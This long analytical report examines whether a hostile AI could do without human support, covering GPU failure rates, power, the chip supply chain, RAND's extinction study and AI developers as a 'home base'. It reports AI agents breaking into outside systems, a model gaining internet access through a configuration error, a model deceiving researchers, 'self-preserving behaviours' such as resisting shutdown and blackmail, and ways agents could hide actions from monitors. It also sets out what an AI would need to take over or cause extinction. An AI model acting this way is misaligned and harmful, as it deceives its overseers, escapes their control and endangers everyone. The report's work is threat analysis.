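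People who argue about what AI systems need from humans often fail to distinguish three aims. An AI might need some copies to run for a few weeks, long enough to finish a plan already under way. It might need to run for years, which means coping with parts that wear out. Or it might need to grow, by adding chips to run more copies or train better models. A well-supplied data centre might keep running for a few weeks without outside help, but growth requires the chip industry.

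### Keeping one copy running

The weights are the easiest part to preserve. Meta's published model Llama 70B has 70 billion of them, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. That fits on a cheap disk, so anyone could keep thousands of copies in different places.

To run the model, a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory next to its processors. The processors are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the memory is high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack beside the GPU in the same package. One GPU often can't hold a whole model. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 70B split across as many as 80 second-hand Nvidia GPUs of a type that came out in 2018. If one of the 80 fails, that copy of the model stops until software moves the failed GPU's share of the work to another GPU.

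GPUs sit in servers, often eight to a server, along with ordinary processors (CPUs), disks, power supplies and network cards, and all of these parts fail. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or one per server roughly every 14 months. Hardware caused 78 per cent of the interruptions, and high-bandwidth memory was the most common cause. Meta's software dealt with most of them by rebooting a server or dropping it from the job. Servers that produced wrong numbers without reporting an error were harder to deal with. Engineers traced 37 such interruptions to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days.

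Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller cluster of 504 newer GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days. A reset or reboot is the standard response to most of the GPU errors it lists. Automatic retries restarted crashed training sessions in 4 of 12 cases, compared with 12.5 per cent when people tried by hand. Three of the 63 servers accounted for over half of the times operators left a machine out of a job.

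A capable AI could probably do most of the diagnosis in both clusters itself, since that work consists of reading logs and running tests, but it couldn't physically replace a failed card.

The network that joins the servers is more reliable. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), each month 0.057 per cent of Alibaba's links between servers and switches fail, and 0.051 per cent of its switches have critical errors or crash. Both rates come to less than 1 per cent a year. Alibaba also connects each server to two switches, so losing one switch doesn't cut the server off.

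A GPU turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so without moving air or water it slows down and then shuts off within minutes. The pumps, fans and chillers that cool it need filters, clean water and repairs. On 19 July 2022, when the temperature in London passed 40°C for the first time, several cooling systems failed at the same time at a Google data centre there, and Google switched off some machines to protect them.

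AI systems also need electricity. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity consumption. In Ireland their share was 22 per cent. When the grid fails, batteries power a data centre for a few minutes until diesel generators take over, usually with a day or two of fuel on site.

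Grids need people to deliver fuel, repair lines and cut back trees. In August 2003, overloaded power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the local utility had let grow too tall. A software fault had silenced the alarms in its control room, so the operators didn't notice in time. The failure spread and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. That grid was fully staffed, and engineers restored most of it within a couple of days. With nobody to repair lines or restart power stations, a similar blackout could be permanent.

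### How fast the chips would fail

If power and cooling held, the number of working chips would still fall. The usual formula for equipment that nobody repairs is

N(t) = N₀e^(−λt)

- N₀ is the number of chips working at the start.
- N(t) is the number still working after t years.
- λ is the failure rate, the fraction of working chips that fail per year. The formula assumes that it never changes.
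- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

In August 2026, Cao and colleagues reported running 128 used GPUs for a year and replacing eight parts, which they put at about 6.25 per cent a year. With λ = 0.0625, a stock of 100,000 GPUs would shrink to about 93,900 after one year, 73,200 after five and 53,500 after ten. Half would be gone after ln 2/0.0625, or about 11 years.

But that treats every broken part as one lost GPU, and the eight broken parts were one GPU, five CPUs and two network cards. The 128 GPUs sat in 16 servers. If nobody had replaced the CPUs, and each CPU failure had stopped a different server, 40 working GPUs would have stood idle. That is a loss of 31 per cent in a year, or a λ of about 0.375, and at that rate the stock would halve in less than two years. Without repairs, an AI might lose most of its computing power because cheap parts failed that any technician could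 replace in minutes.

Other published failure rates vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* extrapolated an annual rate of about 9 per cent from the GPU and memory faults that interrupted Meta's training of an earlier model, although a GPU that interrupts a job often works again after a reset. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and the vendor had to repair many of those failures.

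*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a GPU failure rate of 0.3 a year. This is based on Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran from 2012 to 2019, where GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. The rate looks too high because that average leaves out the GPUs that were still working. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses records of 19,319 Titan GPUs, 78 per cent of which had no failure. If the average GPU in those records ran for three to seven years, the 4,220 first failures imply a failure rate of about 3 to 7 per cent a year, close to what Cao and colleagues report.

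| Basis for the rate | λ per year | Working after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, one GPU lost per broken part | 0.0625 | 94% | 73% | 54% | 11 years |
| Tom's Hardware | 0.09 | 91% | 64% | 41% | 8 years |
| *ReviveMoE*, IBM's lower figure, with no repairs | 0.24 | 79% | 30% | 9% | 3 years |
| *GATE* | 0.3 | 74% | 22% | 5% | 2.3 years |
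| Cao and colleagues, each dead CPU stopping a server | 0.375 | 69% | 15% | 2% | 1.8 years |

GPUs under heavy use can last more than three years. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the popular belief that they can't to an anonymous investor quoting an anonymous interviewee, who was probably paid hundreds of dollars an hour and so had a reason to sound well informed. Goedecke cites the GPUs in the coolest part of the Titan supercomputer's cabinets, where more than 95 per cent survived three years. The air came in at the bottom and warmed as it rose, and GPUs near the top failed sooner. So the failure rate λ would rise if the cooling got worse.

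### What the formula leaves out

A constant failure rate λ gives unrealistic lifetimes when it is estimated from new equipment. Microsoft left a small data centre on the seabed for two years in a sealed capsule filled with nitrogen. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that less than 1 per cent of its servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. That makes λ at most about 0.005 per year, and at that rate half the servers would still be running after 140 years. Parts would wear out long before then. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) treats a constant rate only as a convenient summary that omits early failures of faulty parts, wear in old ones, and events that break many machines at once.

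Part of the improvement in the seabed experiment seems to have come from the absence of people, who bump into equipment, pull out the wrong cables and make mistakes during repairs. Machines in an abandoned data centre might therefore fail a little more slowly at first than they do now.

The biggest omission is that chips need power and cooling. A better estimate of the share of chips still running would be e^(−λt) × G(t), where G(t) is the chance that the site still has power and cooling at time t. With λ = 0.0625 per year, about 99.5 per cent of the chips would still work after a month. If the site had only a one-in-five chance of still having power and cooling by then, the expected share running would be about 20 per cent. Over a few weeks, the estimate depends almost entirely on G(t). Chip failures start to matter over years, and only at sites with a lasting power supply.

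### The chain that makes replacements

An AI that needed new chips would depend on a much longer supply chain. A silicon wafer spends about three months in the factory and goes through more than a thousand steps before it is cut into chips. For the finest layers, lithography machines print the pattern with extreme ultraviolet light. A laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning each one into a plasma that gives off the light, and extremely smooth mirrors focus it on the wafer. Each machine has about 100,000 parts. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, keeps engineers at its customers' factories to maintain them.

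Few companies can do each of these jobs, and in some cases only one. The shares below are for 2024 or 2025.

| What the chip industry needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML is the only seller; Zeiss, in Germany, makes the mirrors |
| The most advanced processors | TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them and takes about 70 per cent of all contract chipmaking revenue |
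| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States, make nearly all of it |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco, both in Japan, make about half |
| High-purity quartz, for the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon | Mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina, supply most of it |
| Tungsten, for connections inside the chip | China mines about four-fifths |

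Marciniak lists manufacturing equipment and specialised knowledge among the things only a few places can supply. The knowledge may be the hardest for an AI to get, because much of it is what engineers at a particular factory have learned about their own machines and never written down.

People have kept this supply chain running through earlier shocks by repairing the damage or finding other suppliers. Ukrainian companies once purified about half the neon that chipmakers used in an older type of lithography laser. After Russia invaded in 2022, chipmakers drew down their stocks, bought neon elsewhere and recycled more. Hurricane Helene closed the Spruce Pine mines in September 2024, and the owners reopened them within weeks.

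Restarting a chip factory is slow even when its staff and suppliers are still available. In February 2021, the local utility cut power to Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, during a winter storm, and Samsung needed more than a month to return to near-normal output.

The number of chips an AI would need to make depends heavily on whether it wanted to last or to grow. If factories add P chips a year, then

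dN/dt = P − λN

where dN/dt is the rate at which the stock of working chips changes. The stock holds steady when P = λN. With a million chips and λ = 0.0625, that takes 62,500 new chips a year. Doubling the stock in a year takes about 1.09 million, more than 17 times as many. The new chips would also need buildings, power and cooling, which Goedecke puts at 30 to 50 per cent of what companies spend on a data centre. Even 62,500 chips a year would need nearly every link in the table, though, because no one can make a small number of advanced chips with a small version of the industry.

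This is why Cotra counts mines and chip plants as part of what a self-sufficient AI population would need. How many people the whole chain employs, and whether robots could replace them, are part of the question of whether industry could run itself.

### The RAND study of extinction

RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, identified a similar requirement by a different method. Its report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove it by looking for ways an AI could kill everyone.

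In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the scientist Michael Vermeer summarised the results for three possible routes to human extinction. Nuclear war seemed unlikely to kill everyone, even with all 12,000 or so existing warheads, because people are too numerous and too spread out. Engineered diseases could in principle come close. But a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species, so the AI would have to hunt down communities that had isolated themselves. Making a few hundred megatons of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer could leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

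The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer wrote that the attempt would fail without all four. The last is necessary, he argued, because killing everyone would take further action after society had started to collapse, and by then the maintainers would be dying too. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report says that in the pandemic scenario, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

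How long the AI would have to keep running depends on the scenario. After a pandemic, finding the last isolated groups could take years, on a grid that had lost most of its workers in the first few months. The greenhouse gas scenario seems less demanding, because industry would have to make the gases before the collapse, while people still ran the factories, and the gases would then keep heating the planet on their own. In that scenario, an AI willing to die with its victims might need to hide for a long time but not to survive long after the collapse. Vermeer applies the condition to all the scenarios, but it is much more convincing for the pandemic.

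In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, replied that an AI in control of humanity would have "billions of years" to carry out its plans and could order some people to build weapons and use them on the rest. On that view, the AI could wait until it no longer needed people to maintain it. This answers RAND's condition only if the AI has already taken control, and the critics discussed at the start of this report doubt that it could.

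### Stockpiles, on-site power and captured machines

A more direct reply is that an AI left alone would still have everything people had built, including the chips in warehouses, the solar farms, the dams and whatever machines it could control over a network. The power therefore wouldn't necessarily fail within a week.

Some of this is clearly right. If most people were dead, demand for electricity would collapse, and an AI in control of the grid could cut off whole cities and save the power for a few data centres. Operators already run many small hydroelectric dams remotely, and solar panels need no fuel and last for decades. Some data centres have their own power. Irish regulators now require new ones to provide generation or storage that matches their maximum draw from the grid, according to Marciniak. Other sources would be harder to keep going. Gas turbines need pipelines. Nuclear reactors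 can run for 18 months or more between refuellings, but they shut down automatically after many kinds of fault, and a person then has to find out what happened before they are restarted.

Stockpiled chips would help too. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses the formula above to work out how much computing a satellite delivers before it fails for good. For a stock of GPUs that runs until the last one dies, the total is N₀/λ. At λ = 0.0625, that equals 16 years of work by the original stock at full strength, and at λ = 0.375, less than three years. An AI could make the stock last longer by keeping most of its GPUs switched off, though idle electronics also age. Companies retire GPUs that still work, so there would be plenty to collect. Cao and colleagues put the price of their type at about $60 each. But the spares would have to be in servers already, since nobody could fetch them from a warehouse.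 Old GPUs also use far more electricity for the same work, which matters if power is scarce.

Better software could make up for some of the losses. If the AI found a way to halve the computing each copy needed, half the chips could run as many copies as before. At λ = 0.0625 it would need one such improvement every 11 years to keep its numbers up, and at λ = 0.375 one every 22 months. It could even grow this way, without new chips, until it ran out of improvements.

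The reply is strongest on the chance that some AI somewhere survives. If 1,000 sites had their own power and each had a 1 per cent chance of still running after five years, about ten would survive on average. If the sites failed independently, the chance of losing all of them would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. But independence is doubtful when sites share designs and software. In Salpekar and colleagues' data, a growing number of disk failures came from one fault in the drives' built-in software that left them unable to save anything. A similar bug could shut down most of the sites in the same year.

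An AI that had prepared could plausibly keep some copies running for years without people. This makes extinction more plausible than the phrase "it would just switch itself off" suggests. But the preparation would be hard to hide, because somebody would have to install the solar panels and load the servers with spares while people were still in charge.

None of these measures produces new chips. AI systems running in ten surviving data centres could design better lithography machines until their hardware failed, but they would still need people or robots to build the machines.

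## AI developers and the human economy as a home base

One reply to the objection denies premise 2, holding that AI systems do have a home society, made up of the companies that build them and the economy that pays for them. An AI system in ordinary use doesn't have to rely on stockpiled chips, because people keep buying new ones to run it on. This reply is about who keeps AIs running, whereas Hanson's claim that they are our descendants is about where they come from.

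### What developers supply

Each of the five things that colonial conquerors got from a home society has a rough counterpart.

| Function of a home society | Counterpart for an AI system | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies | Compute, electricity, cooling and repairs | The developer, cloud companies, power companies, governments |
| Reinforcements | More copies and new versions | The developer |
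| Motive | Goals that come out of training | The developer, by retraining the model |
| Legitimacy | Lawful sale, and customers who let the system act for them | The developer, its customers, courts and regulators |
| Independent lineage | Successor models | The developer |

AI developers and the human economy most closely resemble a home society in the supplies they provide. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and provide the cloud infrastructure it uses to train and run them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026).

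New versions also come quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the newer model did 5.2 per cent better on one test of AI agents, at less than a third of the cost. The same budget would therefore pay for more than three times as much of that work.

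The comparison between a developer and a home society is weaker for motive. Spain could give a successful conquistador standing, and a developer has nothing similar to offer a model. But the developer's training gives the model its goals, so if the model turns out to be misaligned, the developer has given it a motive by mistake.

The comparison also holds only partly for legitimacy. Customers give AI agents passwords and permission to act for them, but only for particular tasks. Charles V could forgive Cortés's disobedience because it had won him Mexico, but a developer would have little reason to forgive a takeover in which it lost control along with everyone else.

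Successor models don't really fit the last row, because AI models still need people to pay for their successors and supply the chips. But people do a shrinking share of the research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI has rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development.

The reply is right on one important point, that suppliers can support a conquest without approving of it, as the governor of Cuba did. A developer that didn't know its model was misaligned would keep paying for the model's compute and would use the model to help build the next one. So a hostile AI could have something like a home society for as long as it hid its goals.

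### How much people are spending

That support was very large in late 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), by Charles Fitzgerald, a commentator who tracks technology companies' investment, puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for buildings and equipment at $720 billion to $740 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives a similar figure of $207 billion and describes all of it as related to AI. That probably overstates the AI share, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but data centres account for most of the growth.

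Customers are also paying more. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). It had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is some 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of about $17 billion a quarter. The company recorded a loss of $104 billion over the nine months, but much of that came from revaluing notes that holders could exchange for its shares. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. In November investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as the largest stock market debut in history.

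Investors can also withdraw their money. The four big spenders lost about $900 billion in market value on one day at the end of October, after they reported their third-quarter results. Business Standard reports that Google, Meta and Amazon were spending more cash than they took in, and that Google's parent company planned to raise $85 billion by selling new shares. The sell-off had not yet had much effect. The top end of Fitzgerald's total had fallen by only $5 billion since July, and Microsoft made the only cut, because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

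Like the merchants who lent money to Cortés, investors in AI expect a profit. But that profit depends on customers being willing to use the models, and customers would presumably stop using them if people noticed a takeover attempt.

### A base that belongs to the other side

The comparison fails because the Aztecs did not control Cortés's supplies, whereas people own the data centres, power stations and companies on which AI systems depend, and could in principle cut those systems off. The Aztecs could attack the road to the coast, but they could not stop ships from leaving Cuba. For the two cases to match, the Aztecs would have had to breed Cortés's horses and make his gunpowder themselves, which would have let them stop as soon as they saw what he was doing.

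OpenAI halted some of its own AI work after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. When OpenAI made the announcement, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

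Anthropic had a similar experience. In July it disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. At the end of August it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused the training and internal use of its most advanced models, for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Later that month the company cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and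 gone beyond the tasks they gave it.

| Period in 2026 | What the company stopped | What carried on | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August, OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; its largest run for longer | Smaller training runs and customer products | It released GPT-6 Astra in September |
| August, Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training, for several weeks | Sales of existing models | It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September |
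| Late September, OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most advanced models, for 11 days | Sales of existing models | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Late September, OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| November, Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller research projects | Training due to start in January 2027 |

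Anthropic's November delay is different because no incident prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safeguards, with more than 100 other employees following them, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic went public, when shareholders might have been expected to object.

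These episodes are evidence against treating developers as a reliable home base for a hostile AI. The companies held back reinforcements several times, within days or weeks of finding a problem, and don't seem to have needed a government order.

The pauses are weaker evidence about supplies. Neither company switched off the models its customers were using. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that work on customer products continued during the August pause, and OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week after the September pause began. In the colonial comparison, the companies held back reinforcements but kept sending supplies. Both also meant to resume as soon as they had fixed something. Permanently withdrawing all compute from a widely used system is a much larger step, and no major developer has had to take it.

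The models involved also did not resist in the way the takeover argument imagines. METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside the leading AI companies plausibly could have started small unauthorised operations, but that these would not have survived a determined effort to shut them down. A company also has to notice a problem before it can respond. In October outside reviewers reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, and that the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

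### The cost of stopping

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. Amodei described Anthropic's delays as costly too. Both companies accepted those costs, but the cost of a short pause is a poor guide to the cost of a long one.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose a company considers only its own interests. It should stop if

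p × L > C

- p is how much stopping would reduce the chance of a disaster.
- L is what the company would lose in the disaster.
- C is what stopping would cost it.

The company should therefore stop once p is greater than C/L. Six weeks of Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is about $8 billion, and its market value settled at around $1.3 trillion after its debut. If a delay cost $8 billion and a disaster would wipe out the whole company, the delay would be worth it once p passed about 0.6 per cent. Delaying training could cost less than this, because sales continue in the meantime, or more, if customers later move to a rival with a better model.

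Switching off all its models for good would cost the company nearly everything it was worth, which is almost as much as it would lose in a disaster. A purely self-interested company would therefore do it only if stopping was almost certain to prevent a disaster. A government that also counted losses to everyone else would want to stop at a much lower probability.

Anthropic does not have to reason in this way. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026) describes a trust whose members have no financial stake and can elect most of the board, while the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Either way, a few people would decide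 whether to cut off supply, much as Vanderbilt alone could stop the ships that brought Walker's recruits. They could act quickly, but an AI that wanted to prevent this would only have to deceive or win over those few people.

The company also warns investors in its prospectus of the risk that its models will show "self-preserving behaviours", including attempts to resist being shut down and behaviour resembling blackmail, according to The Straits Times.

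### Competition between companies and states

A company that stops alone may also lose ground to others that don't. On 28 October Mowshowitz took Anthropic's prospectus to mean that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. He also understood its business plan to depend on using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at that. He was partly wrong, since Anthropic did slow down alone for a few weeks a month later. But it continued its smaller research projects and said these would make up some of the lost time.

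*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks a general halt is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He wants laws that would apply the same rules to every company in the United States and let the government block the training or release of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. A few hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. If competitors agree on limits, each loses less by stopping, but American law wouldn't bind a Chinese developer.

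Competition among developers protects AI systems in general better than it protects any one of them. If Anthropic stopped running a Claude model, its customers could switch to OpenAI's GPT models. A misaligned Claude would gain nothing from the switch unless the rival models shared its goals or would work with it. Spanish conquerors did not have this problem, because ships from Jamaica and Cuba both brought Spaniards.

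### Growing reliance on AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) poses a more serious challenge to the idea that people can always cut off supplies. It argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI planning a takeover.

Their argument is that institutions serve people partly because of votes and consumer choices, and partly because institutions have needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and a government that mistreated everyone would have trouble collecting taxes or raising an army. If AI systems did most of the work, institutions could function without most people's cooperation, and people would lose much of that leverage. Each step could look sensible, because a company or government that kept using slower and more expensive human labour would fall behind. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder for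 people to resist losing it in others, as when companies use money they earn from AI to influence the laws that govern it.

Governments that get most of their revenue from oil are a partial precedent. Many political scientists think such governments are less accountable to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people might still legally own the data centres but be unable in practice to switch them off, because hospitals, payment systems and the power grid would stop too. The human economy would then be much more like a home society for AI, one whose members could no longer withdraw their support without seriously harming themselves.

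People who doubt this can point out that owners keep some power even when they do no work. For example, shareholders can replace a company's directors without working there. Kulveit and colleagues worry that ownership depends on courts and governments, which could come to depend on AI. Their argument is mostly about where present trends could lead, and the pauses of 2026 show that AI companies could still do without their newest models for a few weeks.

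OpenAI's account suggests how that could change. It expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. During the September pause, it had teams of agents look for ways out of the environments meant to contain them, and they found flaws that its staff had missed. When its monitoring software flags a serious violation, automated investigators examine the activity first. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. People still make the final decision, but they base it on evidence that other AI systems have gathered. Scripps News reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, so it evidently plans to keep using models for that research.

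### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can switch off only the copies it controls. With an open-weight model, anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running it, even if the developer changes its mind or goes out of business. Theft would have much the same effect, though fewer people would have the weights. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal.

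To stop an open-weight model, a government would have to find the computers it was running on or cut off the chips and electricity. Cloud companies could refuse to host it, but people with their own servers could keep running it. Users might not want to stop, because the model could be doing useful work for them and they might not believe it was dangerous.

This scattered support is harder to cut off than a single company's, but it is also less useful for a conquest. Thousands of users who each pay for a few servers are not working together, and most would be running the model on their own tasks. The developer could still stop releasing new versions. Users can retrain the version they have, which may change its goals as well as its abilities, but training a much stronger successor takes far more compute than running the old one. That would again require a large data centre, and its owner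 could refuse.

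## Copies, successors and shared loyalty

People who think a hostile AI could do without a home society often start with the number of copies it could make. A soldier takes about twenty years to bring up, while a new copy of an AI model has all the model's skills as soon as a computer has loaded the weights. Whoever controls a large data centre can therefore raise reinforcements faster than any Spanish governor of Cuba could.

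### Karnofsky's 300 million copies

Karnofsky made the best-known count in 2022, in the Cold Takes post that compares AIs to hostile people on another planet. He imagined an AI, built around 2036, that could do any job a person can do remotely from a computer. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the compute that trained this AI could afterwards run a great many copies. The formula is

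copies × time = C/c

- C is the compute available, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.
- c is the compute that one copy uses each second.

Karnofsky set C at 10³⁰ FLOP and c at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, adapting estimates from an earlier report by Cotra. Dividing C by c gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so roughly 320 million copies could work for a year. Karnofsky rounded this to 300 million, which he compared to the US armed forces, saying it was over 100 times their size, including reserves.

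The same formula gives a much smaller number for an existing model. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, published in 2024. The model has 405 billion weights, and a copy performs about two operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes. At 20 tokens a second, which is faster than people read, c is about 1.6 × 10¹³.

| | Compute to train (FLOP) | Compute per copy (FLOP per second) | Copies that could run for a year |
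|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's AI | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| The same AI, if copies cost ten times as much to run | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 74,000 |

Karnofsky's hypothetical human-level AI takes about 26,000 times as much compute to train as Llama but only about six times as much to run. His estimate of the number of copies depends on that gap. If the compute needed to run an AI rose as fast as the compute needed to train it, a human-level AI would start with tens of thousands of copies, about as many as a large company has employees.

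Companies already run copies on that smaller scale. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This excludes the copies serving Anthropic's customers. The agents can't do everything a remote worker can, so they don't confirm or refute a forecast about 2036.

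### Labour without chips

Narváez's men brought horses and weapons when they joined Cortés, but a new copy of an AI brings no hardware. If a data centre can run at most 1,000 copies at full speed and somebody starts another 1,000, each copy runs at about half speed and the total output stays the same. Increasing the output would take more chips and electricity.

One reader of Karnofsky's post raised a version of this problem, pointing out that a developer that had spent its whole budget on training would have nothing left to run copies with. Karnofsky replied that investors who had funded a speculative project would probably put up as much again once it had worked. He may well be right, but then the copies would depend on investors from the start and compete with everyone else who wants compute. In May 2026 Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much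 faster than the world's capacity to produce them, according to *Our latest work*, the publications page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

Copies can increase their numbers by earning money to rent more hardware, which raises C, or by finding more efficient ways to run, which lowers c. Karnofsky expected both, and thought each could speed up the other until there were billions of copies. Copies can improve their software without needing anyone to rent them more hardware, so this is their closest equivalent to colonists growing their own food.

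Karnofsky did not think numbers would be enough, because people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers were. The AIs would therefore need what he called an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories safely. People might rent it for them in return for money or promises, or under threat. The AIs might also falsify records so that a company's own servers seemed to be doing the company's work, or make a deal with a government. Karnofsky thus accepted that the AIs would need a home base, but he expected a large, skilled population of them to be able to get one.

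### Who produces the next generation

Copies of one model would soon fall behind newer models, so a lasting AI population would need successors. At present every model is shaped mainly by people, since it learns from their writing and its developer chooses the data and writes the tests. When developers start a new generation from random weights, as they often do, the new model inherits nothing directly from the old one's weights.

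Older models do help produce newer ones, though, and their role grew quickly in 2026. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

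Those are a company's figures about itself, with ratings produced by its own models. METR made a more independent check with access to Anthropic's internal data. Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the reason and guessed that the main cause was AI itself. METR's team disagreed about some of this, and the speed-up may not extend to messier work that is harder to grade. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted many of the findings. In a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to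 training on its own.

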